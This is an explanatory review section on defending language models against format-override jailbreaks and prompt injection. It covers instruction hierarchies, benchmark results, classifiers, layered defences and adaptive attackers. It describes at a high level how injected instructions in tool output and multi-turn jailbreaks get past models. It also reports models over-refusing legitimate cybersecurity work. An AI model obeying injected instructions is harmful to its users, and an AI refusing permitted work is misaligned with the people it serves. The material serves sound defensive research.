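Most format overrides are legitimate, so a defence cannot block them all. A useful defence either sets whose instruction takes priority when two conflict, or checks whether a request or reply is harmful regardless of its form. Developers can combine both with broader safety training, such as training on SafeStyle's style-matched refusals or on the mixed grammatical forms that Klerings and colleagues tested.

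### The instruction hierarchy

An *instruction hierarchy* ranks instructions by source, so that lower-ranked ones cannot override higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea for language models in 2024, with system messages at the top, then user messages, then tool results. OpenAI has since added developer messages between system and user messages.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn this ranking into a precise rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source i. The model goes through the sources from highest to lowest and updates the set of acceptable responses:

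Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

So the model obeys a lower-ranked instruction if it can do so without breaking a rule it has already accepted, and otherwise ignores it.

Suppose a library's system message requires every reply to be a valid JSON record. A user then asks who wrote *Emma* and wants all the values in lower case. Lower-case values are still valid JSON, so the model honours the request and gives the author as "jane austen". If the user asks for free prose instead of a record, the model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the user's request and still returns JSON. If the user asks for a prose explanation and the record has a text field, the model can put the explanation there.

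If a user asks for both lower-case values and free prose in one message, the formula taken literally discards both requests, because Cᵢ combines everything from that source. A sensible model would drop only the request that conflicts.

The formula also lets any source add a rule that doesn't conflict with the others. If a user asks for a summary of a letter and the letter contains an instruction to use rhyming couplets, a rhyming summary satisfies both, so the model would write one. OpenAI's Model Spec gives such text no authority, so the model should treat the instruction as part of what it is summarising.

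### Training a model to apply the ranking

A model in training may break a higher-ranked rule because the task is too hard, even if it ranked the sources correctly. If another model grades its answers, it may learn to fool the grader. It may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. To avoid these problems, Guo and colleagues kept the training tasks simple, graded the answers with short programs, and included harmless requests that look forbidden, for which a refusal counts as a failure.

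Many of the tasks are format rules, such as "Output must be valid JSON", a required word, or a ban on emoji. Harder tasks combine two to six rules. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers prepare a higher-ranked instruction, a program that checks whether a reply obeys it, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message.
2. A second model without safeguards writes a conflicting message for the slot, tests it on the model in training, and revises it according to the result. It has a limited number of tries.
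3. The model in training answers the final message several times, and the program scores each answer.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the successful answers more probable.

Because the attacking model tests its messages on the current version of the other model, the attacks become harder as training proceeds. The researchers applied the method to GPT-5 mini, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
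|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who could adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message after training | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Attacks resisted in OpenAI's fixed prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Share of chats in which its answer beat that of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

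Safety improved even though none of the training tasks asked the model to recognise dangerous content. The model seems to have learned something general about respecting higher-ranked rules. It was also safer than the original model when both were given the same policy, so the text of the policy doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, but scores on the two preference measures fell slightly. A version trained without the harmless look-alike requests scored a little higher on safety (97.4 against 95.7 percent) but much lower on helpfulness (61.3 against 77.3 percent), so a test of safety alone would have favoured it.

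### Format rules against users and documents

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) measures how well models keep format rules under pressure. It contains 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asks the model to break a system rule. In others, text in a tool's output, such as an email or a web page, is written to change what the model does for the user. The researchers ran every test five times on 32 model configurations.

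One of the seven categories covers rules about language, wording and structure, which closely match format overrides. The table shows how often some of the models resisted attempts to change the format.

| Model | Attempt by the user | Attempt in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98.2% | 52.8% |
| GLM 5 | 82.3% | 38.0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 85.4% | 5.0% |
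| Qwen 3 235B | 62.0% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.5% | 49.8% |

On average, models resisted only half of the injected instructions in tool output to change format, the lowest figure for any category there. They resisted unauthorised actions much more often. GLM 5, for example, resisted 91.8 percent of injected instructions to take an unauthorised action, but only 38.0 percent of those to change format. Training may have concentrated on the more dangerous cases. An injected request to add a disclaimer or change the language also often leaves the user's task possible, so a model can comply without detecting a conflict, as with the rhyming letter.

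The two columns are not strictly comparable because they cover different format rules. The first covers system rules such as banned words and required formats, while the second covers injected instructions to use, for example, capital letters, emoji or another language. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested.

Stronger wording in the system message helped, though not always. When users directly asked models to break a plainly stated rule, average compliance with the rule was 78.3 percent. Adding an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2 percent. When the system message also dictated the exact refusal, the average fell to 85.0 percent, and DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6 to 41.1 percent. Models had to both follow the original rule and give the required refusal to pass this last version, so they may not have broken the original rule more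 often. The drop does show that many models don't reliably reproduce a fixed refusal, which is a reason for applications not to depend on one exact sentence.

A detailed warning about prompt injection raised average resistance to instructions in tool output from 63.4 to 76.2 percent across all categories. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, while Qwen 3 235B stayed near 5 percent. A warning in the prompt can therefore help a model use its existing training but cannot replace that training.

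### Conflicts between whole tasks

Most training on the instruction hierarchy uses conflicts between a rule about form and either another rule or a task. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noted that two existing training sets, including one by Guo and colleagues, contain no conflicts between two whole tasks. They published 9,544 examples of such conflicts in October 2026.

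Each example contains two messages, each with an instruction for processing the text of the other. The instruction in the system message might be to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the one in the user's message is to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The correct response puts the user's instruction inside tags without following it. The model has to treat the lower-ranked instruction as text to process, just as it should treat a command in a letter it is summarising.

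The researchers measured success with a ratio:

conflict resistance = performance with the conflict / performance without it

A model that completes 80 percent of tasks normally and 60 percent under conflict scores 75 percent for conflict resistance. After training on the new examples alone, average conflict resistance on four benchmarks rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little, rising by 1.7 points for Qwen and falling by 1.1 for Gemma.

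Adding the examples to a set of more familiar conflicts also improved results, by 18.0 and 10.5 points. In one case, the rules of a game required the model to repeat an action in brackets, but a lower-ranked message asked it to respond in Hebrew. The model trained only on familiar conflicts translated the action, while the model trained on both kinds gave the required reply, "[spin]". Training on conflicts between tasks can also improve resistance to a format override.

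A few scores rose above 100 percent, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues call this over-defence and conclude that training also needs examples without conflicts. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

### When the user chooses both the request and the format

Ranking instructions by source helps most when an instruction comes from someone with no right to give it. In an ordinary jailbreak, the user supplies both the harmful request and the format rule, and users are normally free to choose the format. The hierarchy then protects a refusal only if a higher-ranked rule forbids the content. The table applies Guo and colleagues' formula to a harmful request.

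| Higher-ranked rule | User's format rule | Responses that remain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No apologies, no "cannot" | Any reply without those words, including harmful ones | The hierarchy gives no protection |
| No harmful instructions | No apologies, no "cannot" | Refusals in other words and harmless replies | The model keeps the format and declines |
| No harmful instructions | Only A, B, C or D, all of them harmful | None | The model ignores the format and declines |

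A model that has a rule about content can use the format the user asks for and still withhold the harmful answer. It needs to break the format only when the format allows no safe response.

Developers intend such a rule to exist everywhere. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several companies' documents as a ranking that puts the trainer's own safety rules above every message, including the system prompt. But those rules may not appear in the conversation. If the model learned them only through safety training, applying them depends on the same training whose effect a format override can weaken.

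Stating the rule in the system message can help. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent in a model that had both hierarchy training and a written safety policy. Anthropic likewise found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Developers who build on a model without such instructions may get less protection than users of the company's own product. Role confusion can also undermine a written rule, because ranking the sources of instructions helps only if the model correctly identifies each source.

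### Classifiers that judge content

A classifier outside the model can stop harmful content even when a format rule has weakened the model's own refusal. An input classifier can block a request before the model answers, and an output classifier can withhold the reply. Some companies also use classifiers that read the model's internal activity. OpenAI added these for GPT-5.6 to detect the misuse of its models for cyberattacks. Such classifiers should in principle work against format overrides, because several studies described earlier found signs of harm in the internal activity of models that had stopped refusing.

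Searching for particular phrases takes much less computation, but it is as unreliable in a filter as in a scoring method, because a reply can apologise and still be harmful. A search for prompts that ban apologies would flag the one from the company with the late delivery and miss the one with the letter-only rule. A program can check exactly whether a reply contains a banned word, as the graders of Guo and colleagues do, but a list of words can't define what makes an answer harmful.

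A classifier that judges meaning still has to understand the format. If the main model can write in a cipher that a smaller classifier cannot read, the model again has an ability that its safeguards don't cover. Verse, rare languages and answers spread over several JSON fields may cause similar problems. Developers should test classifiers on the same unusual formats as the models they protect. The application also needs a way to report that a classifier has blocked a reply, such as the separate refusal fields described earlier.

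False alarms are the main cost. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

h × r / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 percent of them but also flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2 percent of the requests it blocks are harmful.

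Anthropic's Claude Fable models show how a company can make false alarms less harmful to users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that everyone can use it. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its classifiers reacted to about 5 percent of ordinary queries, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An older model, Opus 4.8, then answered those queries, which is less disruptive than a refusal.

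Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, most of the reduction came from fewer false alarms.

Some requests are hard to classify because their purpose is unclear. According to The Indian Express, researchers at the security company LayerX found in 2026 that Claude would attack a network if they said they were testing its defences. Blocking such requests could stop criminals, but could also stop companies from testing their own networks. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused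 legitimate ones more often.

### Several layers at once

Companies generally combine these defences. OpenAI describes three layers: refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and later investigation of misuse. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that bypassing one layer does not bypass the others. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first:

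P(harmful reply gets out) = P(model complies) × P(classifier misses it, given that the model complied)

If the model complies with 10 percent of attacks and the classifier misses 5 percent of the resulting replies, 0.5 percent of attacks succeed. But if a format weakens the model's safeguards and also makes its replies harder to classify, the classifier might miss half of those replies, and 5 percent of attacks would succeed.

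Guo and colleagues added an output monitor to their trained version of GPT-5 mini. The monitor was the same model, instructed to check whether the reply followed the hierarchy. The success rate of human attackers fell from 11.7 percent (31 of 265 tasks) to 7.1 percent (19 of 268), a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The monitor may have shared the model's weaknesses because both were the same network.

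Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection in a web browser were much more effective. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by the GitHub user hugobowne, lists figures from an April 2026 system card in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 80.4 percent of the time without added safeguards and 7.4 percent with them. For Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, one of 148 attacks succeeded without the safeguards and none with them, so the safeguards had little left to block.

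### Why good test scores can mislead

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, so a model could resist every format in the test and still fail on a new one. A real attacker is *adaptive* and can respond to a failed format by learning from the result and trying another. Piercosma Bisconti, who worked on the study of harmful requests in verse, told reporters that poetry is only one of countless ways to restyle a prompt.

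Guo and colleagues' trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's fixed prompt injection test. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack it on tasks from the training set's categories, and let them revise their prompts as often as they liked. Each combination of task type and system had a shared bounty, usually $510. The attackers still succeeded on 11.7 percent of tasks, compared with 36.2 percent for the original GPT-5 mini. They averaged 52 attempts per task on the trained model and 33 on the original, with success rates per attempt of 0.4 percent and 1.5 percent respectively.

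The researchers also trained an attacking model by rewarding it whenever it broke the hierarchy. Its success rate against the improved model began low and rose throughout training. An output monitor slowed this rise, although it had seemed of little use in static tests. In those tests, extra defences such as repeating the higher-ranked instruction or rewriting the reply had helped the original model. For the improved model, they brought small gains in robustness with a larger loss of ability, and some reduced both. A developer who relied on static tests might have removed a monitor that helps against a determined attacker.

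Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injected instruction in the tool tests by McCauley and colleagues, but attacks on it succeeded four times out of five in Anthropic's browser test when no safeguards were added. The tests used different tasks and methods, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the model's perfect score in the tool tests did not predict its safety in the browser.

Longer conversations also give an attacker more chances. VentureBeat cites an outside test by the company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent over several turns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), cited by Guo and colleagues, found that stronger adaptive attacks get past existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. These results cover many techniques, so they do not show how much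 changing the format alone helps an attacker.

### How well current models resist

The newest models are much harder to jailbreak than those of 2023, but progress has been uneven. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including during long tasks. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards around the model for GPT-5.6, and for GPT-6 Astra it did more work on the safeguards built into the model.

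OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the company saw jailbreak resistance fall in these successors to GPT-6 Astra and adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the new limits restrict some legitimate research on software flaws, and that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

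Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. The bounty programme 0DIN retested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new Claude model, and 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before finishing its tests and expected the last figure to rise. Old jailbreaks are also a fairly easy test, since Anthropic may already have trained against them. In a statement accompanying Fable 5, the company said it suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance.

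Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). The company later added a classifier to block a different technique, which had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. This is a strong result, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block unknown techniques.

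Resistance to prompt injection does not always improve with resistance to jailbreaks. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula in Norway found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked injections less effectively than before. They criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline, and noted similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

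Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, released in September. The underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In November, Mowshowitz noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that some measures of harmlessness had declined further, though most scores remained very high. A model's own refusals can therefore weaken slightly from one version to the next while the classifiers around it still prevent the most serious misuse.

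### Limiting the damage

Damianakis and Psounis note that since late 2025, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly that prompt injection can be contained but not fully solved. Some designs therefore restrict what an application can do regardless of the model's output, for example by controlling which data may reach which tools. These designs can give firm guarantees about actions and the movement of data, but they do not stop the model from treating data as instructions, so a hostile document could still change the wording or layout of a summary.

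Practitioners consider an agent especially dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted text, and can send information out. They assume that no training makes an agent safe once it has all three. The energy company in the earlier example could process each customer's letter separately, and could also avoid the combination by giving the model no access to other records and no way to send messages.
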